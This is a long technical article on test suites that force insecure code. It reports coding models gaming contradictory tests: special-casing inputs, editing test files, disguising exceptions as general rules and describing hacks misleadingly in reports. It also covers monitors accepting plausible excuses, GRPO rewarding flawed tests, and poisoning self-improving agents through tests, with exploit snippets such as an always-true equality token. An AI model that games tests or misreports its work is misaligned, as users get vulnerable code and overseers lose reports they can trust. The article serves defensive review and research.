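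Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the test files read-only preserved more of their performance on those tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. It didn't stop special-casing or other ways of cheating.

Hiding tests or making them read-only has mixed effects when a test requires a vulnerability. A model that can't see the test will usually fail it, unless it would have written the vulnerability anyway. A model that can see the test but not edit it can't keep the program secure by changing the test. It can still report the conflict, but this helps only if somebody reads the report.

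Zhong and colleagues also let models that found an error in the task end the attempt by submitting a fixed phrase asking for human intervention. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less.

A second model that reads the transcript can catch some of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case they missed, the task was to make Django's database code use the setting `database` instead of the outdated `db`. The altered test passed only if `db` took precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this, justifying it as backward compatibility, and the monitoring model accepted the justification.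 The same excuse would sound natural for an MD5 digest or a file mode that an old program had always used.

### Results for 2026 models

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) report a similar experiment, which they ran in September and October 2026 with 20 small Python tasks, such as recognising palindromes. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the description. They asked the model to follow the description and not to modify the test file, but also told it that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts. An attempt counted as cheating if the model edited the test file or if its program passed the unedited contradictory test.

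| Model | Cheated | Edited the tests | Explained the conflict clearly when cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 0 | 19 of 103 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 18 | 30 of 83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 9 | 23 of 78 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 | 0 of 120 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 0 | 70 of 83 |

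The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts. But Claude models do sometimes cheat. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (43%), compared with 5 of 90 for Opus 5.5 and 2 of 60 for Haiku 5.5. None of the three passed a conflicting task.

In 97% of the 467 cheating attempts, the other models' reasoning showed that they had recognised the contradiction between the test and the task, according to two language models that read the transcripts. Only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly. In a temperature conversion task, for example, one test expected 100 °C to convert to 210 °F instead of 212 °F. GPT-5.6 Sol special-cased the value and described it in its report as the test suite's "calibration expectation". In about a third of the cheating programs, the model disguised the exception as a general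 rule.

Ozer and Nti then added a sentence to the instructions telling the model to give the description priority over a contradictory test, leave such a test failing, and explain why. No model cheated in the 280 attempts that followed, and in 279 of them the model reported the conflict. Before the change, the five models that cheated had done so in 88% of the comparable attempts.

Much of the "cheating" may therefore have been a guess about what the user wanted. If the user says that acceptance depends on passing the tests, a model could plausibly conclude that it should follow even a strange test. But the guess matters for security, because task authors can't clarify every conflict, especially those they haven't noticed.

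A notice that a human auditor would review every file change reduced cheating less reliably. It lowered the cheating rate from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3 and from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but hardly changed the other models' rates. For the five models in the original plan, the overall effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### What each response would mean for security

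If a model follows a test that forces a vulnerability, every user gets the vulnerability. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped a rule that the description applied to all inputs, because one test contradicted it. The equivalent for `save_token` would be to create every token file with `0o644`.

Adding an exception for a test's exact input limits the damage only with some tests. In a binary search task, Gemini 3.6 Flash returned the wrong value for the exact list and target in the test and used a correct algorithm for everything else. Such an exception does little harm in the test that requires a specific MD5 digest, but in the master password test it creates a backdoor because the code must accept that password.

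Returning an object that claims to equal everything can be worse than the flaw in the test. The earlier test of session tokens expected one exact value from a predictable generator. This version passes with strong random tokens:

```python
class Token(str):
    __hash__ = str.__hash__

    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def new_token():
    return Token(secrets.token_hex(16))
```

With this workaround, the comparison in the test always succeeds, and so does every other `==` comparison with the token. If the server keeps the token in memory and checks `sent == token`, it accepts whatever the visitor sends, so an attacker does not need to guess the token, even a predictable one like the test required.

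A version of `hash_password` that counts its calls could return the MD5 digest that the test expects on the first call and use Argon2id afterwards. On the live site, the first password set after each restart would then get an MD5 hash.

If the model edits the test, the program can remain secure. Qwen3.7-Plus described one of its edits as fixing a bug in the test file, which would be a fair description of changing `0o644` to `0o600`. But a model that edits tests without permission can also remove a security test and give the same explanation. The secure program also fails if the grader restores the original test.

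The best of these responses is to report the conflict. The model keeps the program secure, leaves the test failing and explains the problem to someone who can decide whether to change the program or the test. This delays the work and depends on that person recognising the danger.

These differences affect how to interpret the cheating rates. If the models in Ozer and Nti's experiment had behaved the same way with the master password test, all 103 cheating attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol would have produced a backdoor, because it never edited the tests. Qwen3.7-Plus would have produced 65, and its other 18 attempts could have been secure. This assumption may be too pessimistic, since a model might be more likely to refuse a master password than a wrong temperature.

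### When the task is silent

In these experiments, the description stated the correct behaviour, so a careful reader could find the contradiction. Many tests that force a vulnerability don't contradict the description. A task such as "fetch the exchange rate" doesn't mention certificates, so if the test requires `verify=False`, the model has to recognise the danger without help from the description.

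*Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) gives two examples of agents that built a testing mistake into a program as if it were a requirement. Fawcett's tool examines an existing web application and generates a description and tests. A separate coding agent then uses these to rebuild the application without seeing the original code.

In one case, the generated test typed text into a page before the page's code was ready for it, so the text was lost. A user would rarely type that soon. The agent bypassed the framework's normal handling of input to make the test pass. In the other case, the tool captured a page while a counter on it was still running, so the recorded text contained "0" but the screenshot showed "104+". An agent with a weaker model wrote "104+" into the page as fixed text, without a counter.

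Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and Fawcett notes that they may have the same cause, since in both the tool dealt with the page at the wrong moment. He marked the report as superseded in October 2026 and corrected several of its other claims, but the list of corrections doesn't mention these cases. Neither case created a vulnerability, though an agent could build an old program's insecure file permissions into a new one in the same way.

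### How training rewards the flaw

A model that follows a bad test writes a bad program, and if the test is part of the model's training, it may also change what the model writes later. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. It describes GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training method that has the model attempt a task several times and compares each attempt with the others in the group.

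Let *r*ᵢ be the reward for attempt *i*, which is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. Its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / (*s* + ε),

where *m* is the mean reward of the group, *s* is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Of the eight attempts at `save_token` in the first section, two were insecure and passed, while six were secure and failed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each insecure program gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each secure one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training on these advantages pushes the model towards writing insecure code and away from writing secure code.

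If none of the eight passes, every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The test can therefore reinforce the flaw only in a model that already writes it at least occasionally, and the rarer a pass is, the larger its advantage. If a share *p* of the group passes, each passing attempt gets an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*), so a single pass among eight gets +2.65.

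If the model writes the flaw in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight contains at least one insecure program with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. If the task comes up 20 times during training and the rate stays at 1% until the first pass, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 80%. Once all eight programs in a group have the flaw, the advantages are zero again, and nothing in this task trains the model to stop writing it.

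Some versions of the method change the numbers but not the direction. One omits the standard deviation, which gives +0.75 and −0.25 in the example. Another discards groups in which all the rewards are equal, which provide no training signal.

### Tests that accept too much

The closest controlled experiment on training, Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), studied a milder fault, in which tests accept some wrong programs along with the right ones. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses, then trained copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 short Python tasks, using GRPO with groups of eight. Half of the runs were rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other half using about 105 generated tests per task. Zhang kept everything else the same and repeated each version with five random seeds.

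The weak tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training but did little measurable harm. After 400 training steps, the models trained on the strong tests solved only 0.20 points more of the new tasks, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance that a difference of up to 1.5 points would count as harmless. He also found bounds below that limit in two other small models.

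Despite the harmless result, the weak tests did reward some wrong programs. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests found that 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the stronger tests, such as invalid inputs. The wrong programs had the same kinds of mistake that the models made before training, and their share of the rewarded programs didn't grow during training.

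Even a few tests that force vulnerabilities could matter, because a test that strictly forces a flaw never rewards a secure program. Tests that are only weak do less harm. They give right and wrong programs the same reward, so the right ones still gain in most groups.

A quantity from Gupta and Joshi's survey expresses the difference. They write ρ⁺ for the probability that a test accepts a bad program and ρ⁻ for the probability that it rejects a good one. The useful part of the reward is proportional to

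*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

which is the pass rate of good programs minus that of bad ones. A weak test that accepts every good program and 20% of the bad ones has *J* = 0.8. If "good" means working and secure, a test that strictly forces a flaw has ρ⁻ = 1, so *J* = −ρ⁺. This is negative as soon as any insecure program passes. According to the survey, coding models trained with randomly flipped test results learned more slowly when *J* was small, didn't learn at zero and collapsed when it was negative.

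The average *J* is a poor guide to the effect of a few harmful tests among thousands of good ones, because they would barely change it. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas a test that forces a flaw rewards the same flaw every time. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python". The model learned to trigger the error, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker made this error only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

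In some groups in Zhang's experiment, every passing program was wrong, so wrong programs received all the positive advantage. These groups made up 12% to 14% of those with at least one pass, depending on the model, and their share didn't grow. This is mildly reassuring, but the wrong programs varied widely (all 55 in the largest cluster of errors were distinct), whereas a test that always rewards `0o644` or `verify=False` gives the model one simple thing to learn. The models were also small and the training short.

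Tests that reject correct programs are easy to produce. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites failed on the correct solution.

### Agents that evolved on tests that force a flaw

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) describes an experiment that used tests requiring vulnerabilities and then examined what the coding agent wrote elsewhere. The agents in the study improve themselves. Each one works through a set of tasks, reads the record of its successes and failures, and rewrites its own instructions and tools for the next round, while its underlying language model stays the same. The title refers to a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson described a compiler that puts a backdoor back into every new version of itself.

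The researchers took the role of an attacker who controls the tasks and tests but can't modify the agent. They first hoped to use tasks that contained vulnerable code without requiring it, but in preliminary trials, tests that only vulnerable code could pass worked best.

Their main example resembles the earlier test with a self-signed certificate. The agent had to write five functions that fetch web pages over an encrypted connection. In the poisoned version, every test server used an untrusted certificate, so any program that verified certificates failed. The clean version differed only in using trusted certificates. The agent could not see the tests while it worked, and no assertion referred to verification.

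The attack succeeded against Hyperagents, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent added instructions to itself that often switched verification off, including in new tasks that involved ordinary public websites and gave no reason to do so. A developer who later used this agent would get code vulnerable to man-in-the-middle attacks without having seen the tests that caused it.

The attack failed at first against another agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine. This agent normally looks for general improvements to how it works, such as better file editing, and in early trials it never wrote the kind of tool the attack needed. It became vulnerable only after the researchers changed one of its internal prompts to encourage reusable code. Running on the model Qwen3.5-397B, it then wrote itself a tool that supplied code for fetching web pages, always with verification off, and used the tool in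 new tasks. This result is weaker evidence of a practical danger, since a real attacker couldn't have changed the prompt, but it suggests that an agent is harder to contaminate if it avoids learning from the details of individual tasks.

The type of flaw mattered too. Tasks meant to induce a backdoor that returned sensitive data when a keyword appeared were much less effective. The researchers had at least partial success getting models to load YAML, a text format for settings, unsafely and to switch off the signature check on JSON Web Tokens. As with `verify=False`, a short piece of code that is useful in many programs makes the test pass.

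Contamination often persisted when the agent continued to evolve on clean tasks. A plausible reason is that flawed code still passes the clean tests, so the agent has no reason to fix it.

No published experiment of this kind seems to cover models whose weights change during training. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) poisoned the training data of models that learn from automatically checked rewards, but this made the models give harmful answers after a trigger, not write insecure code. Research on secure coding usually treats the tests as trustworthy. *PRECEPT* (2026), for example, assumes that no adversary controls them. It is therefore unknown how strongly a model trained on tests like the `0o644` assertion would favour the flaw in other programs.

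Zhang's design would suit the question. One could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with tests that require `0o644` and the other with tests that require private permissions, then ask both for programs that store secrets in other ways. Runs with different numbers of harmful tests would show how many it takes to make those programs less secure.

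## Finding and rewriting tests that require insecure code

A reviewer can find many of these tests by running the suite on two programs that do the same job, one secure and one with a known flaw. If the secure program fails and the insecure one passes, the suite may require the flaw.

### Running a suite on a secure and an insecure program

For `save_token`, the two programs need to differ only in the permissions they leave on the file:

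```python
def make_save(mode):
    def save_token(token, path, log):
        path.touch(mode=0o600)
        path.write_text(token)
        path.chmod(mode)
        log("token saved")
    return save_token

secure, insecure = make_save(0o600), make_save(0o644)
```

Four assertions about the file give four different outcomes:

| Assertion | Secure program | Insecure program | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
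| The file contains `abc123` | Passes | Passes | Permits the flaw |
| Only the owner has access | Passes | Fails | Detects the flaw |
| The mode is `0o644` | Fails | Passes | May force the flaw |
| The mode is `0o640` | Fails | Fails | Unclear |

The last assertion is also harmful, because it requires a file that the owner's group can read. Both programs fail it, since neither creates such a file. They would also fail a harmless assertion that expects `0o400`, which lets only the owner read the file. Both programs also fail if the suite contradicts itself or the test machine lacks a library. Somebody therefore has to read the error messages when both fail.

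A secure program that fails the tests doesn't prove that every secure program fails. It may fail because of an unrelated difference, such as the wording of a log message, so the two programs should be identical apart from the flaw. A secure program that passes is better evidence because it rules out strict forcing. To rule out practical forcing as well, it should be a program that a developer would normally write, not one that special-cases the tests.

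It helps to run the whole suite first and then each assertion separately. Python's `unittest` stops a test method at its first failed assertion, which can hide a harmful one later in the method. But separate runs alone would miss assertions that force a flaw only in combination.

### When the reference solution is insecure

Many teams have only one reference solution, usually the code that the project released. If that code creates the token file with `0o644`, the team is comparing two insecure programs. Both pass the `0o644` assertion, so it looks harmless. The assertion that only the owner has access fails on the reference solution, so a team that discards every test its reference solution fails would delete the security test and keep the one that requires the flaw.

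Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, state the assumption behind such checks as

*B*(*T*₀) ⊆ *B*(*P*) ⊆ *B*(*G*),

where *B*(*T*₀) is the behaviour that the tests check, *B*(*P*) the behaviour that the task requires and *B*(*G*) the behaviour of the reference solution. If the task requires a private file, the `0o644` assertion breaks the first inclusion and an insecure reference solution breaks the second.

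Their system looks for requirements that a passing program may have violated, writes tests for them and keeps only the tests that the reference solution passes. It found violations in 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) by recent models on five benchmarks. It can't find a violation that the reference solution shares, because it discards any test that the reference fails. This is a real risk when the reference comes from a public project, since every task in SusVibes began with a human developer's vulnerable code. Someone should therefore try to attack the reference solution before relying on it.

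### The check on real vulnerabilities

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* compares vulnerable and fixed versions of code in this way for 226 CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities). For each CVE, an AI agent wrote a functional suite and a security suite, and a script then ran both in a fresh environment. The functional suite had to pass on both versions, while the security suite had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one. A functional suite that required the vulnerability would therefore have been rejected, because it would have failed on the fixed version. The suites for 215 of the 226 CVEs met these conditions, and five security experts then reviewed them.

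The researchers also added the lines of the fix to the vulnerable code as comments. This program had to fail the security suite, which ruled out tests that only search the source for the right words. Another control was an agent that changed nothing in a project with code missing. It should have failed both suites on all 762 candidate tasks, but it passed at least one suite on eight of them. Most of these had a service that couldn't start without the missing code, so the security suite had no running service to attack. A program that does nothing can therefore pass a security suite, and that pass means little unless the program also passes the functional suite.

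A task description can also require a flaw, so a second AI agent and the experts looked for sentences that only the vulnerable code could satisfy. In one acceptable description, the program parses each file in an archive "as YAML into a mapping". No function is named, so both the unsafe and the safe YAML loader fit. The expert review took 20 to 45 minutes per vulnerability. A second expert independently reviewed 30 tasks and agreed with the first on more than 93% of them.

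The check uses only one fixed version of each program, so a security test can pass the check and still reject every other way of fixing the same flaw.

### Security tests that accept only one fix

*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,450 working programs that two AI agents had written for 347 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Each task had two sets of security tests, one that the project's developers had added with their fix and one that AI agents had written.

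| Security tests | Vulnerable programs rejected | Secure programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| By the developers | 98.3% | 16.7% |
| By AI agents | 98.6% | 2.8% |

The developers' tests rejected roughly 106 secure programs, 68 of them because a test required some detail of the original fix. This happened only four times with the AI agents' tests. The problem was most common for flaws with several good defences, such as resource exhaustion.

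In the following example, a visitor who isn't logged in requests a page for staff:

```python
page = staff_page(user=None)
self.assertEqual(page.status, 403)       # accepts one defence
self.assertNotIn("salary", page.body)    # accepts any defence
```

A site that redirects the visitor to its login page returns status 302, which fails the first assertion even though the response reveals nothing. The second assertion checks whether the attack worked. This kind of check appeared in 87% of the AI agents' suites and 48% of the developers'. An empty page would also pass the second assertion, so the suite needs another test to check that a member of staff can see the page.

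The way the tests were written probably explains much of the difference. One agent read only public reports about the vulnerability and described what an attacker could achieve, without seeing the project's code. A second agent then wrote tests for each form of the attack. It could run them on the original fix, but it was told to use the fix only to check the tests, not as a source of assertions.

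Both error rates may be too low. When the two sets of tests agreed on a program, the researchers assumed the result was correct, so they couldn't detect a secure program that both sets rejected. They settled disagreements by having a language model attack the program, and checked some of its conclusions by hand.

Tests that accept only one fix don't require insecure code, since vulnerable programs nearly always fail them too. They still matter for training, because if a vulnerable program passes tests that reject all the agents' secure programs, only the vulnerable one is rewarded. The developers' tests rejected all the secure programs on 33 of the 183 tasks for which the agents wrote at least one.

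Wang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on successful attempts. The share of tasks it solved securely rose by an average of 6.2 percentage points when they used the AI agents' tests to select the attempts, and by 4.4 points when they used the developers' tests. But the AI agents' tests covered 679 tasks and the developers' tests only 431, so the better result may come partly from more data.

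### Tests that go beyond the task description

Most research on overly strict tests concerns ordinary bugs. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having three annotators review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500 without major problems. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500) had tests that reject correct programs. It didn't audit the other 362. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in a harder collection, SWE-bench Pro, were broken, with overly strict tests among the main causes.

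Expert audits are slow, so Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried to automate them in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the task description and the tests and judge whether every reasonable correct program would pass. Each gives a score from 1 (the tests check what the description specifies) to 4 (the tests check how the programmer wrote the fix). The method flags a task if both scores are at least 3. On tasks with known answers, it flagged 89% of those with overspecified tests and 4% of the others.

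The method flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-bench Pro (35%). One flagged task is to fix a Django form that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. Its test passes only if the form returns the string `0-0-0`, which isn't in the task description. The 30 best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of its flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

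That gap could also mean that the flagged tasks are simply harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 relax the tests on flagged tasks, changing only demands that the description leaves open. A relaxed suite had to meet three conditions:

- at least one of its tests still fails on the unrepaired code,
- the reference solution passes,
- programs that passed the original tests still pass.

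They then ran the relaxed tests on 2,186 programs that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 1,331 of them (61%) passed. They counted a program as failing if the model had declined to relax its tests.

Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to relax tests that neither judge had faulted, because any weaker test lets more programs through. In this comparison, 29% of the programs that had failed the original tests passed the relaxed ones, most of them on five tasks. In four of those five, the programs they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The comparison supports the flags, but it doesn't show that all 1,331 programs are correct. The model that relaxed the tests was also one of the judges, so its agreement with the flags is not independent evidence.

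These judges would probably flag the `0o644` assertion if the description didn't mention permissions, because the assertion accepts only one of several possible modes. They wouldn't flag it if the description also asked for a file that everyone can read. They check whether the tests match the description, but both can require the same vulnerability. A reviewer who uses such a method for security should also check whether a working program that protects its users would pass the tests.

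### Proving that a test contradicts the task

In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) try to replace a model's verdict, which is still an opinion, with a proof that anyone can check. They use Lean, a programming language in which people can also state theorems. A small core program, the kernel, checks every proof, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof.

SpecGuard works in three steps:

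1. A model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a Lean program.
2. The model separately translates the tests into Lean.
3. It connects the two, and Lean checks whether the intended behaviour passes the tests.

If it fails, SpecGuard has shown that

¬∃*f*: Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*),

which means that no program *f* can satisfy both the translated description and the translated tests.

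Here is a simplified version for `save_token`, with a description that allows only the owner to access the file:

```lean
def allowed (mode : Nat) : Bool := mode % 64 == 0   -- description
def demanded : Nat := 0o644                         -- test

theorem conflict : allowed demanded = false := by decide
```

The remainder when a mode is divided by 64 is its last two octal digits, which set the permissions for the group and everybody else. For `0o644` the remainder is 36 (`0o44`), so the mode isn't allowed. With `by decide`, Lean proves this by calculation.

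Biyani and Dvijotham tested SpecGuard on 349 SWE-bench tasks with deliberately altered tests, similar to those in ImpossibleBench. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected 57.0% of the conflicts and proved 51.1%. It wrongly cleared 8.1% of the tasks and marked the rest inconclusive. The same model without Lean, with five votes per task, wrongly cleared 39.8%. On the unaltered tasks, SpecGuard reported conflicts in 6.0% and the model without Lean in 2.3%. SpecGuard did less well on 22 real conflicts from public projects, detecting nine and proving eight.

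One altered test in the study led an agent to write a vulnerability. The task asked for code that gives a visitor a new session ID in certain circumstances, which protects against session fixation, where an attacker gets a victim to use a session ID the attacker already knows. The agent deleted the line that changes the ID and reported that all tests passed. SpecGuard could in principle catch this conflict between the test and the task description beforehand, because the description asked for the protection.

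The proof covers only the translations, which can be wrong. The researchers inspected 60 proofs and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. In one case, an altered test expected an error, but the translation had no way to represent errors. The model inserted a statement that the test fails, and Lean accepted a proof unrelated to what the test required.

Unwritten security requirements are a bigger gap. If `save_token` is described only as storing a token and logging a message, the `0o644` assertion has no permissions rule to contradict. SpecGuard should then return "inconclusive", but it could return "no conflict" if the old code creates files with `0o644` and the model treats that as the intended behaviour.

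In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered assertion concerned behaviour that the description didn't specify. SpecGuard was inconclusive in 56.9% of its runs on these tasks but produced a proof in 32.0%. Those proofs deserve extra scrutiny, because the rule that the test contradicts must have come from the surrounding code or from the model's own assumptions.

Treating every inconclusive result as a warning would catch about 92% of the conflicts but also hold back about 24% of the sound tasks. Adding the sentence "only the owner may access the token file" to the description has a smaller downside and makes the conflict provable. This works only if the description is trustworthy, because someone who can change both the description and the test can write the same vulnerability into both so that they no longer conflict.

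### Why scanners miss these tests

Security scanners search source code for dangerous patterns, but some skip tests. gosec, a scanner for Go, ignores test files unless the user adds the `-tests` option, and Semgrep, which supports many languages, ignores folders called `test` or `tests` by default. Bandit, a scanner for Python, scans tests by default, but many projects exclude them because it reports every `assert` statement. Defaults change between versions and projects override them, so the surest way to find out whether a scanner checks tests is to put an obvious flaw in a test file and see whether the scanner reports it.

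Scanning the tests would help only a little anyway. The line `get.assert_called_once_with(URL, verify=False)` makes no web request, so a rule that looks for unverified requests may miss it. A rule that looks for insecure file permissions may also miss the `0o644` in the permission test, because it is only a number in a comparison.

Scanners are more useful on the application itself. If one reports `verify=False` there, a developer can remove the argument in a scratch copy and run the tests on both versions. Any test that passes only on the original needs a closer look.

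### How a repair can go wrong

Without the `0o644` assertion, the suite no longer requires the flaw, but it can't detect the flaw either. Relaxing a test too far also lets insecure code pass. In one of Aggarwal and Hu's examples, the task description specifies a folder under the user's home directory for data from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, but the original test requires a different folder. The relaxed test accepts almost any absolute path that contains the name `pylint`, including `/tmp/pylint`. On a shared Linux machine, any user can create that folder before pylint does and put files in it for pylint to read. The relaxed test met all three of the study's conditions because none of them requires wrong programs to fail.

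Weak tests can let insecure code into training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* examined 873 programs that had passed their tests. The recorded attempts at these programs were then available to train a coding model. A model reviewer judged 60 of the programs (6.9%) wrong. One was a login service that no longer required an encrypted connection or checked which signature method a request used.

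Replacement tests can also be wrong. In the same audit, 61.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's repair tests failed on the reference solution. A model that judged the repairs without running them was often wrong too. Of its claims that a test blocked a wrong program, the researchers could check 61 by running the code, and 30 of those were false. Discarding tests that failed on the reference solution left 42 claims, of which 16 were false. The judge reported seven tasks as repaired, but only one was.

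Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and a later version of the process did much better. For 290 of 324 wrong programs in the same training data, the later version produced a test that the reference solution passed and the wrong program failed. Running the tests on both programs makes these repairs trustworthy, as long as the reference solution is secure.

A replacement test should also check something the task requires. Yao and colleagues have a second model review each new test, judging what the program must do only from the task description. Without this step, the new test may also be overspecified, requiring an accidental detail of the reference solution.

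### A review procedure

Few teams can examine every test by hand. Engineers needed 404 hours to repair or retire 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Teams can use automatic methods to choose which tests to review first, since Aggarwal and Hu's two judges cost about 7 cents per task and SpecGuard about 26 cents. A person should still review tests that involve passwords, permissions, certificates, logins or outside input, even if no tool flags them.

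1. Write down what an attacker must not be able to do, before reading the test. For the token file, no other user may learn the token.
2. Prepare at least two secure programs with different designs, and have somebody try to attack them. Copy one and add the suspected flaw, changing nothing else.
3. Run the whole suite on each program in a fresh environment. A missing library or a failed connection doesn't count as a result. If the suite has a time limit, include the slowest machine that runs it.
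4. If the secure programs fail and the insecure one passes, run the assertions separately to find the cause. If no single assertion explains the result, try them in combination.
5. Check whether the rest of the application makes the function's result safe, as when it feeds an MD5 digest into Argon2id.
6. Find out where the demand came from. The version history may show that somebody copied it from old output, or changed a single expected value without explanation. If the task description makes the same demand, correct that too.
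7. Replace the assertion with one that checks whether the attack succeeds, and keep a separate test for the feature that the original was meant to protect.
8. Run the new suite on all the programs, and on one that does nothing. Only the secure ones should pass.
9. Have someone other than the author approve the change, and keep the insecure program with the tests so that later reviewers can repeat the comparison.
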